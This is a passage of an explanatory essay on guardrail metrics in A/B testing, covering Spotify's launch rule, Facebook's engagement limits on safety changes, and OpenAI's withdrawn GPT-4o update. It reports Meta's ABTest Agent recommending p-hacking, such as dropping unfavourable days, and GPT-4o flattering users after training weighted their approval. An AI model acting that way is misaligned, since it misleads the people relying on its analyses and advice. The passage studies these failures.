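With a hundredth of the users, the inferiority test still finds no significant harm, even though purchases could really have fallen by 5 percent. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, calls the inferiority and non-inferiority tests philosophical opposites, since a change passes the inferiority test when there is no evidence of harm but passes the non-inferiority test only when there is evidence that any harm is within the margin.

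Many companies still rely on the weaker standard. *Neutral Is Not Free*, a Meta paper by Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), discusses changes that should make no difference to users, such as a software upgrade. Most experimentation platforms approve such a change if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. A team can therefore get almost anything approved by testing it on too few people, while a team that tests on a very large number may have its change rejected over a trivial loss.

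### Spotify's launch rule

Spotify's experimentation platform combines the tests of individual metrics into one recommendation. In Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, the company explains that it built the first version of this system in early 2020, after studying how its teams were already using their metrics. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give the rule and its mathematics. The platform recommends launching a change only if

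1. at least one success metric improves significantly,
2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test,
3. no success, guardrail or other monitored metric deteriorates significantly, and
4. no quality test finds a fault in the experiment.

Success metrics are the ones a team wants to improve. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail metric, in case the extra music merely replaces podcasts. The platform also checks whether music or podcast minutes have fallen and whether more users have had a crash. As in Microsoft's classification, a metric's type depends on its role in the decision, but Spotify also gives each type its own statistical test.

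A metric can pass its non-inferiority test and still deteriorate significantly, as in the bottom row of the table above. Schultzberg and colleagues test for deterioration partly to guard against margins that are too wide. Spotify can run these tests repeatedly during an experiment, with methods that account for the repetition, and stop early if something goes wrong. In simulations with 100 checks, the deterioration test detected about 73 percent of changes that worsened a guardrail metric by its full margin and raised a false alarm for about 5 percent of harmless ones.

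Smaller losses are harder to detect. In an experiment as precise as Spotify's original example, a change that truly lowered purchases by 0.3 percent would pass both the non-inferiority test and the deterioration test about 78 percent of the time.

Spotify's rule does not use a single OEC. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that designing an OEC usually takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that a single criterion may not suit a large and varied business. They add that a complicated formula can make results hard to understand.

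Their success metrics do the same job without weights. The drawback is that Spotify's rule counts a barely useful gain in one success metric as much as a large one, and lets the others worsen by amounts too small to detect. Amazon's formula, by contrast, weighed the revenue from an email against the cost of the unsubscribes it caused. Under Spotify's rule, though, even a large gain cannot make up for a failed guardrail.

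### Why guardrails need more power but no stricter significance level

Analysts often demand stronger evidence when they test several metrics, because every test adds a chance of a false positive. If a team tests five independent success metrics at the 5 percent level, a change that does nothing has a 23 percent chance of appearing to improve at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵). The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent among the tests, so each of the five uses a 1 percent level and the total chance of a false positive stays below 5 percent.

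Spotify makes this correction for success metrics, where one improvement is enough, but not for guardrail metrics, where a change has to pass every test. Suppose a change truly worsens one of ten guardrail metrics by the full margin. The test of that metric will wrongly pass the change at most 5 percent of the time. The change can launch only if it passes this test and nine others, so

P(passes all ten) ≤ P(passes the test of the damaged metric) ≤ 5%

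This holds however the metrics are related. Extra guardrails can only lower the chance of launching such a change.

The same requirement makes good changes more likely to fail. Here a test's power is the chance that it passes a change that has no effect on its metric. If each test has 80 percent power and the ten metrics are independent, a harmless change passes all ten with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

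About nine in ten harmless changes would therefore fail at least one test. With five guardrails, about two thirds would.

Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more power. If a company is willing to reject 20 percent of good changes and has G guardrails, each test may reject a good change only 20/(G + 1) percent of the time. The 1 is for the requirement that a success metric improve. With ten guardrails the limit is 1.8 percent, so each test needs about 98.2 percent power. A good change's chance of failing at least one of the eleven requirements cannot exceed the sum of its chances of failing each, which is 20 percent. The correction for Spotify's full rule is slightly larger, to allow for false alarms from the deterioration and quality tests.

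To check the method, Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics, five guardrail metrics, two further deterioration metrics and two quality tests. They ran each set-up 100,000 times and compared their correction with two alternatives. One made no correction, and the other applied a stricter significance level across the metrics without giving the tests more power. The table shows how often the rule recommended launching a change that improved the success metrics and harmed nothing, against a target of 80 percent.

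| Relation between metrics | No correction | Stricter significance only | Spotify's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 26% | 32% | 86% |
| Only success metrics strongly correlated | 21% | 27% | 84% |
| Only guardrail metrics strongly correlated | 62% | 76% | 95% |
| All strongly correlated | 62% | 76% | 95% |

Neither alternative reached the target, and both rejected more than two thirds of the good changes when the guardrail metrics were independent. They did better when the guardrails were strongly correlated, because those tended to pass or fail together. Spotify's correction met the target every time, but it allows for the worst case, so a smaller experiment would have been enough in the cases where it reached 95 percent.

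When none of the metrics had truly changed, the corrected rule led to a launch recommendation in at most 4.5 percent of simulations. Without any correction, the rate reached 11 percent when the guardrail metrics were strongly correlated and the success metrics were independent.

These error rates are per experiment, so at 4.5 percent, a company that tested 1,000 variants with no effect would still launch about 45 of them.

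### The pressure to widen margins

A company with unlimited users could keep adding guardrails and giving each test more power. The number of users that a non-inferiority test needs is proportional to

σ² × (z_α + z_β)² / m²

where σ is the standard deviation of the metric, m is the margin and the two z values depend on the permitted error rates. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, z_α is 1.64. The other value, z_β, is 0.84 for 80 percent power and 2.09 for 98.2 percent.

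By this formula, ten guardrails need about 2.3 times as many users as a single guardrail tested at 80 percent power, and a hundred need about 3.3 times as many, so each additional guardrail soon adds few users. The size of the margin matters more, since halving it quadruples the number of users needed. One noisy metric with a tight margin can determine the size of the whole experiment, because all the metrics share the same users.

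A company that wants to protect more aspects of its product must therefore find more users, reject more good changes, or accept more harm. In the example with ten guardrails, a team could get the necessary power without adding users by widening every margin by half, say from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. This has no downside during the experiment, and it makes the change easier to launch.

Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* advises teams to choose a margin small enough to represent a genuine tolerance for harm, but large enough for a test to confirm with the available sample. For some metrics, no margin meets both conditions. The team should then conclude that the experiment cannot show the change to be safe, but if it wants to launch, it has a reason to choose a margin larger than the harm it would really tolerate. Spotify warns that teams that start using margins too early usually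 set them so loose that everything passes or so tight that harmless changes fail.

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to show that a treatment with some other advantage, such as fewer side effects, is not less effective than the existing one by more than a set margin. The European Medicines Agency advises them not to choose a larger margin just because a smaller one would require too many patients. Totton, Julious and colleagues (2024) summarise this guidance in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* and report that only 54 percent of the 114 trials they examined justified their choice of margin.

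Even small permitted losses can accumulate. In clinical trials, the concern, known as bio-creep, is that a slightly worse treatment passes a trial and becomes the standard for the next one, so that over time patients receive less effective care. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used simulations based on 174 real trials to estimate how often a treatment that passed would actually be worse than the existing one. The median was 56 percent when they assumed that 69 percent of all new treatments were worse, so the margins filtered out only some of the inferior treatments.

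The same can happen to a website, because the company tests each change against a version that includes the changes it has already launched. Each non-inferiority test covers only one change, so the company would need a long-term holdout group like Bing's to measure the total loss.

Teams can also leave a guardrail out. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to include some metrics because including them would require too many users. If decision-makers then consult those metrics anyway, the calculated error rates no longer apply to their decision.

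Another option is an inferiority test, which needs no margin and does not increase the number of users Spotify's planning method calls for. Many Spotify teams start with these tests, but Schultzberg writes that almost all of them use non-inferiority tests within a year. Alcain and colleagues, by contrast, write that practitioners often abandon non-inferiority tests because they cannot get enough users.

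Alcain and colleagues propose a measure that remains usable in small experiments but becomes stricter as the uncertainty grows. It estimates the expected loss from a launch:

expected loss = probability of harm × average size of the harm if there is any

A company can calculate both parts from the measured effect and its standard error, if it assumes that all effects were equally plausible before the experiment. For the measured fall of 0.2 percent in Spotify's original example, the expected loss is about 0.23 percent. The expected loss rises to 0.32 percent with a quarter of the users, and to 1.1 percent with a hundredth.

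At Meta, thresholds of 0.3 percent for reviewing a launch and 1 percent for blocking it fitted past decisions by a committee of experts. With the same thresholds, the shop would launch the change after the original experiment, review it after the experiment with a quarter of the users and block it after the smallest one. Teams would therefore no longer benefit from testing on too few people.

The evidence for these thresholds is thin. Alcain and colleagues had only 17 past decisions, three of them against launching, and they set the thresholds to match those decisions. The simple probability of harm matched the decisions equally well, because all the experiments were about equally precise.

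They also warn of a "safe" winner's curse, in which a team keeps revising and retesting a change until a lucky result passes the guardrails. A harmful change with a 5 percent chance of passing each test is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 independent tests. They propose shrinking noisy estimates towards the typical effect of past changes, but leave this to future work.

### Deciding before the results arrive

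The calculated error rates hold only if a company fixes its metrics, margins and duration before anyone sees the results. Spotify lets teams set margins for a whole area of the product, so nobody can choose a convenient margin afterwards. According to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025 with a standard set of guardrail metrics.

Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, explains that every experiment must include company-wide guardrails, such as app stability, and local ones for the feature under test. Guardrails "force the conversation", Rydberg writes, but teams still make the final decision.

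The 42 percent in the title is the share of experiments that Spotify rolls back after guardrails detect a problem. It is a poor measure of how much harm the guardrails prevent, because Spotify's definition also counts experiments in which the success metric merely failed to improve. It also leaves out harmful changes that passed.

A team can also follow the procedure and then dismiss the result. *When A/B tests tell you what you want to hear* (Rydberg, 2026) describes teams that accept favourable results at face value but respond to unfavourable ones by arguing that users resist change or that the sample was unrepresentative. Rydberg accepts that a team can have good reasons to overrule an experiment, such as an expected benefit that takes six months to appear. In that case, the team should write down its reasons and name a long-term metric to check at 90 days.

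AI assistants make it much easier to look for a more convenient result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ABTest Agent, which helps employees retrieve and check experiment results but leaves the launch decision to them. A language model chooses which analyses to run, and conventional code calculates the numbers. This makes the agent less likely to invent a result, but it can still choose a misleading analysis.

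In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. It suggested, for example, removing readings from unfavourable days. Some employees asked for this kind of help, and their prompts occasionally worked. One prompt read, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In another, an employee said the results would become significant without a particular date and asked the agent to find valid reasons for removing it.

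Suppose a company runs a two-week experiment on a variant that has no effect. The planned analysis has a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If an employee looks at each week separately, the chance that at least one week shows a significant difference is almost 10 percent. The two weeks also contain eight overlapping seven-day periods to try. Removing bad days can also bring a guardrail metric back within its margin. Such a search used to take an analyst hours, but the agent answers each new request in seconds.

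Meta now audits completed sessions for this behaviour. The audit covers searches for significance across metrics or time periods, and attempts to exclude data or prolong an experiment after seeing its results. Meta can't forbid all exclusions, because some data are faulty. In one case, the agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was counting events twice on days when experiment versions changed. Employees may therefore examine any data when tracing a fault, but Daley and colleagues hold that launch decisions should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began.

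*Inference after coding agents* (2026) offers a statistical correction for AI agents that analyse data selectively. Researchers rerun the agent and its analysis on many subsamples of the data to estimate how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on whether the result looks favourable, and can then adjust the reported significance level accordingly. The paper warns against relying on an agent's own caution about p-hacking, which provides no statistical guarantee. The correction covers only the agent's choices, so it would not account for an employee who opened ten separate sessions and reported only the best result.

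## Facebook: engagement limits that held back safety changes

A company can set a guardrail on any metric, including engagement, which is how often people use a product and how much they comment, react and share. A change that makes the product safer may fail an engagement guardrail because people use the product slightly less.

The best-documented case is Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to American regulators and Congress. The documents show how Facebook scored its News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the site, and how it treated proposals that would have lowered the score.

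### The meaningful social interactions score

In 2017 Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and writing fewer posts of their own. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook's analysts never established the cause but suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from friends. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also cited research that watching such material passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. In January 2018 he announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall.

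The MSI score gave points for each response to a post. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook gave 30 points for some replies to invitations. A comment counted as significant if it contained roughly five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It arranged the feed to produce as much MSI (meaningful social interactions) as possible and used the same points to measure success.

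Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They based the weights on a survey and on experiments. The survey asked over 69,000 people in five countries which responses they found meaningful, and the experiments were used to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey work seemed limited because the document mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments.

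This formula scores a quarrel the same way as a friendly conversation. Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes from friends, whose responses count in full, so it scores 100 points. A political post that gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments from friends scores 10 + 100 + 300 = 410 points. Even if every response came from a stranger, the political post would score 123.

The score worked by its own standard. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note described by Metz lists time spent on the feed among the gains. But in surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

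### What the score rewarded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking it or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining because it depended on Facebook for readers, but Facebook's own research supported his complaint. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers. Other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

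Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. This is an example of Goodhart's law outside the company, and an A/B test is poorly suited to detecting it. Facebook tested three strengths of the score on some of its users before launch, but a party has little reason to rewrite its posts until the new ranking applies to everyone, because only a small share of its readers are in the test.

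The weight Facebook gave the angry reaction shows how long a known fault could last. According to a news report carried by Canal Meio, an employee asked in 2017 whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would favour controversial posts, and colleagues replied that it could. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook cut the weight of all reactions from five to four in 2018. In 2019, they write, its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Proposals to give different emotions different weights still failed, and a staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out".

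In September 2020 Facebook finally set the angry reaction's weight to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. They also found that users' activity on Facebook was unaffected, so there was no trade-off to justify the delay.

### Safety changes that had to spare engagement

Other safety proposals did threaten engagement. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, explains the general procedure. Teams tried each new machine-learning model on a small share of users and discarded it if it reduced engagement too much. The rule also applied to models that caught posts breaking Facebook's standards. With a routine test like this, a company can reject a safety measure without any executive considering it.

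One disputed part of the ranking was "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook weakened it for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change. After a meeting with Zuckerberg, she reported that he was open to a test but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

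Facebook kept to the narrower version, with exceptions for a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. This weakened the measure because software first had to recognise a post as civic or health-related, and dangerous posts that it missed would keep their boost. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan to test broader limits in countries at risk of violence, notes that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many of them.

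In another case, a team asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that the first version made objectionable posts less visible but also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

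An engagement limit tends to produce such compromises. If engineers have already tuned a feed to produce nearly as many sessions as possible, small changes reduce sessions very little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose full demotion would cut views of harmful posts by 20 percent and sessions by 1 percent. At half strength, it might cut harmful views by 10 percent and sessions by only 0.25 percent. A strict limit on lost sessions would allow the half-strength version but block full demotion.

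Bing could assume that people who came back more often were satisfied, but people may also return to a social network to continue an argument. Even if the number of sessions accurately measured Facebook's value to each user, it would not measure the harm that a popular falsehood does to other people, which is closer to what the survey asked about.

Instagram, also owned by Meta, faced a similar choice in Project Daisy, which tested hiding the number of likes on other people's posts. A case study by Harvard's Shorenstein Center reports that likes became less important to teenagers and their well-being improved, while revenue and engagement measures fell. Instagram later let users choose to hide like counts. Hiding the counts had also made popular posts harder to identify, so the lost engagement may not fully explain the decision.

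More direct evidence about a launch decision came in August 2026, in a trial in Oakland, California, where four American states accused Meta of designing its products to hook children. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts users to pause after a long session. He said that about two in every 1,000 teenage users took up Instagram's features against excessive use, according to *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026). By his account, staff considered switching the reminder on by default, but Instagram refused because managers feared a loss in its core metrics. In this case, an engagement limit could therefore block a safety change on the basis of a forecast.

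### The same two metrics with their roles reversed

Calling engagement a guardrail makes it sound secondary. Suppose a company launches a change only if the OEC improves and the guardrail metric worsens by no more than 0.5 percent. The table applies this rule to three invented changes, ignoring statistical noise. In one column, the OEC is the reduction in misinformation views and the guardrail is engagement. In the other, the two are switched.

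| Change | Views of misinformation | Engagement | OEC: less misinformation | OEC: more engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild demotion | −10% | −0.3% | Launch | Reject |
| More reshares | +0.4% | +1% | Reject | Launch |
| Strong demotion | −25% | −1% | Reject | Reject |

Swapping the metrics' roles reverses the decisions on the mild demotion and the extra reshares. The strong demotion fails either way, even though it improves safety the most. Making safety the official measure of success doesn't help such a change if the company tolerates only a tiny loss of engagement.

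To launch the strong demotion, the company would have to widen the engagement margin or assign misinformation a negative value, as Amazon did with unsubscribes. In a weighted OEC, the demotion would pass if the company valued a 1 percent cut in misinformation more than 0.04 percent of engagement.

### Meta's defence

Monika Bickert, Meta's head of global policy management, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2021), "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety". The company told Metz that it had based MSI on extensive research, tested several versions and kept refining the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will exploit any optimisation, and said that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and reduce the resulting harm. Spokesman Joe Osborne told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the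 effect on time spent, and that their sources had no authority over decisions.

Some refusals had other explanations. Sources told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had blocked a tool that would have told users they had interacted with false news, and had restricted another that demoted posts that attracted hateful comments. The sources blamed fear of a conservative backlash. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, disputed this and said that lost usage was not the reason either. He said the first tool had worked less well than hoped and the second could have punished publishers for their followers' comments.

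Facebook did accept some losses in engagement. It launched MSI expecting people to spend less time on the site. After the November 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the quality of news publishers, although Rosen said the company had always meant this to be temporary. In 2021 Facebook began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects. Meta later restored some political content in response to shifts in engagement, according to Social Media Today.

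Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an experiment in which Facebook turned off News Feed ranking. People hid 50 percent more posts and engagement fell, but revenue rose because users scrolled past more ads while looking for something interesting. Facebook kept ranking despite the lost revenue, much as Bing declined to profit from its bug. This counts against a simple profit motive, but since ranking also increased engagement, the decision is consistent with Facebook protecting engagement.

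Facebook spokesman Andy Stone rejected the idea that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, many of which were older than Facebook. Later research partly supports him. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that people given a chronological feed were not significantly less polarised than those with the usual one, though the experiment may have been too short. However, this result is about people's attitudes, and Facebook had already found in its own tests that limiting reshares reduced misinformation.

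Zuckerberg also published a statement suggesting that critics had picked documents to create a false picture, as CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* recounts. Selection does make it hard to judge how often Facebook put engagement first, because that would require a full list of its safety proposals, with the measured effect on engagement and the outcome of each. But a selective archive can still be good evidence of a particular decision, and Volichenko's testimony did not come from Haugen's documents.

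In the Oakland trial, Meta's lawyers argued that the company had recognised the risks of overuse and tried to address them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the emphasis on how few people used the break reminder, according to ABC11's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). He also said he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

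### Wrong weights, missing measures or the intended result

The weight on the angry reaction was clearly wrong. Facebook could remove it without losing activity, so even a company that cared only about engagement had no reason to keep it. The formula had other faults of this kind. A comment of a single full stop once counted as much as 15 likes, and a few posts had ranking scores as high as a billion, so halving a post's score to demote it could still leave it at the top of the feed.

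The score used in 2018 had no term for the quality of a discussion, which helps explain that year's launch. Missing measures are a weaker explanation for the later refusals, because by 2020 Facebook could estimate how a change affected misinformation and inflammatory posts. Its experiment plan listed both beside MSI and sessions, but the company let a drop in engagement stop a launch.

For those later decisions, the record best supports the third explanation, that the metrics correctly measured something executives wanted to keep. In April 2018 analysts found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was balancing MSI with more video in 11 countries. Facebook was willing to give up some MSI within months to keep users, but Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI to reduce misinformation more widely.

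This doesn't mean that executives wanted the misinformation. They may have believed that heavy use showed people valued the product. Evidence about their broader goals is mixed. In a separate trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers produced a 2016 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by 12 percent over three years. Good Morning America (2026) reports that he replied, "we changed that". The email predates MSI and does not concern any particular launch.

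The staff who studied the harm had little power to set the weights and limits. Data scientists chose the original points, but changing the weight of the angry reaction required senior managers to be comfortable with valuing emotions differently. In July 2020, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Zuckerberg's limit was a "material" loss of MSI, so he could decide what counted as too much after seeing the results. Spotify asks teams to set a margin beforehand, partly to prevent this.

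Managers also had personal reasons to avoid testing the limit. Volichenko testified that if a safety feature caused a large drop in core metrics, several levels of leadership would have to explain the drop to their superiors. Hao reports that employees, whose pay depended on completing projects, learned to abandon those that met resistance from above. Ideas abandoned this way might never reach an experiment, so even a complete list of rejected launches would understate how much the engagement limit held back.

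## OpenAI: a ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

By 2020 Facebook could measure much of the harm that its engagement limits left in place. OpenAI's launch tests had no such measure in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. It praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

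OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short note from the days after the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add an account from inside the company in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

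### One training score from several signals

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. For each one, engineers developed many small changes to the training process, tested them separately and combined the promising ones. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies like those that scored well.

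The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the signals it chooses and the weights it gives them shape how the model behaves. It therefore faces the same trade-offs in training as a company designing a weighted OEC.

For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

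Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the training score is

score = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user approval

and that a frank reply gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.675 |
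| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training starts to favour flattery once w, the weight on approval, passes 40 percent. Two changes that each added 25 points to w would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would reverse the ranking. Only a test that measured flattery in the combined model could reveal the problem.

### The tests and the testers

OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, that covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

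According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and ran A/B tests of those on a small share of users. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and how people use the product. Four employees said users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

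OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought HH seemed off because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and validated users in extravagant language. In its own account, OpenAI reports that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and some worried about its tone and style.

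Managers had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. They launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this decision wrong.

### The withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

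That version, GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote during the withdrawal that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, though these cases cannot be used to determine how much any one version contributed.

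Because GG already flattered people, an A/B test against it could show only the effect of additional flattery. Flattery could therefore build up over a series of updates, like the small losses that Spotify's margins permit, unless the company also measured it against a fixed standard or compared new versions with a much older one.

### Why the measures agreed

Offline scores, user ratings, side-by-side preferences and daily return all supported HH, or at least showed no problem with it. Their agreement was not independent confirmation, because none of them measured flattery, and flattery could raise all three of the measures taken from users. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model, so Goodhart's law applied in both training and testing, and the same ratings in the A/B test were a poor check on the result.

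A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users preferred HH. Participants also had little chance to notice the problem during the test, because each saw praise only for their own ideas. After the launch, people could compare examples online and notice that everyone was getting the same praise.

OpenAI at first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Google had corrected a similar mistake in its advertising. But HH also did better on daily return, which is already a less immediate measure than a thumbs-up. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This resembles Bing's reasoning about sessions per user, but people also return to a companion that always agrees with them.

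OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. It and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these problems, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the result makes it hard to assume that people who return often are satisfied.

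But users don't always reward flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people discuss economic decisions with chatbots, some of them instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again.

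These differences are tiny, and the kind of flattery may matter. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for rating chatbots' flattery, finds that people tend to trust a chatbot more and intend to use it more when its manner is excited. HH and GG also differed in ways other than flattery, so the A/B test could not isolate what users had liked. Staff who later examined HH's components concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

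### A missing metric or an overruled warning

OpenAI's explanation supports two diagnoses. If the launch tests lacked a metric for sycophancy, the company should add one. If managers gave too little weight to their testers' judgement, they should give it more, because a sycophancy metric will protect against flattery but not against other faults that nobody measures.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Yet sycophancy was already against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, and its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the early research, in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then tested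 five assistants for sycophancy in longer written replies.

An existing test might still have missed HH's main fault, because the early tests measured whether a model adopted the user's opinions or errors. A chatbot can avoid both and still call a mediocre business plan brilliant. OpenAI needed a test of excessive praise and validation, and might not have known that until it saw the failure.

The evidence for the other diagnosis is that people noticed the problem before the launch, though accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the problem. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, in which case the company knew more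 than its test reports recorded.

No score counted against HH because OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy, but the decision to overrule the testers' warning contributed more to the launch. OpenAI could have delayed the update and investigated without a metric. A bad sycophancy score would have been harder to dismiss than a tester's unease, although Facebook's managers had numerical evidence of harm and still refused changes that reduced engagement.

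Commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

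### Behaviour as grounds to block a launch

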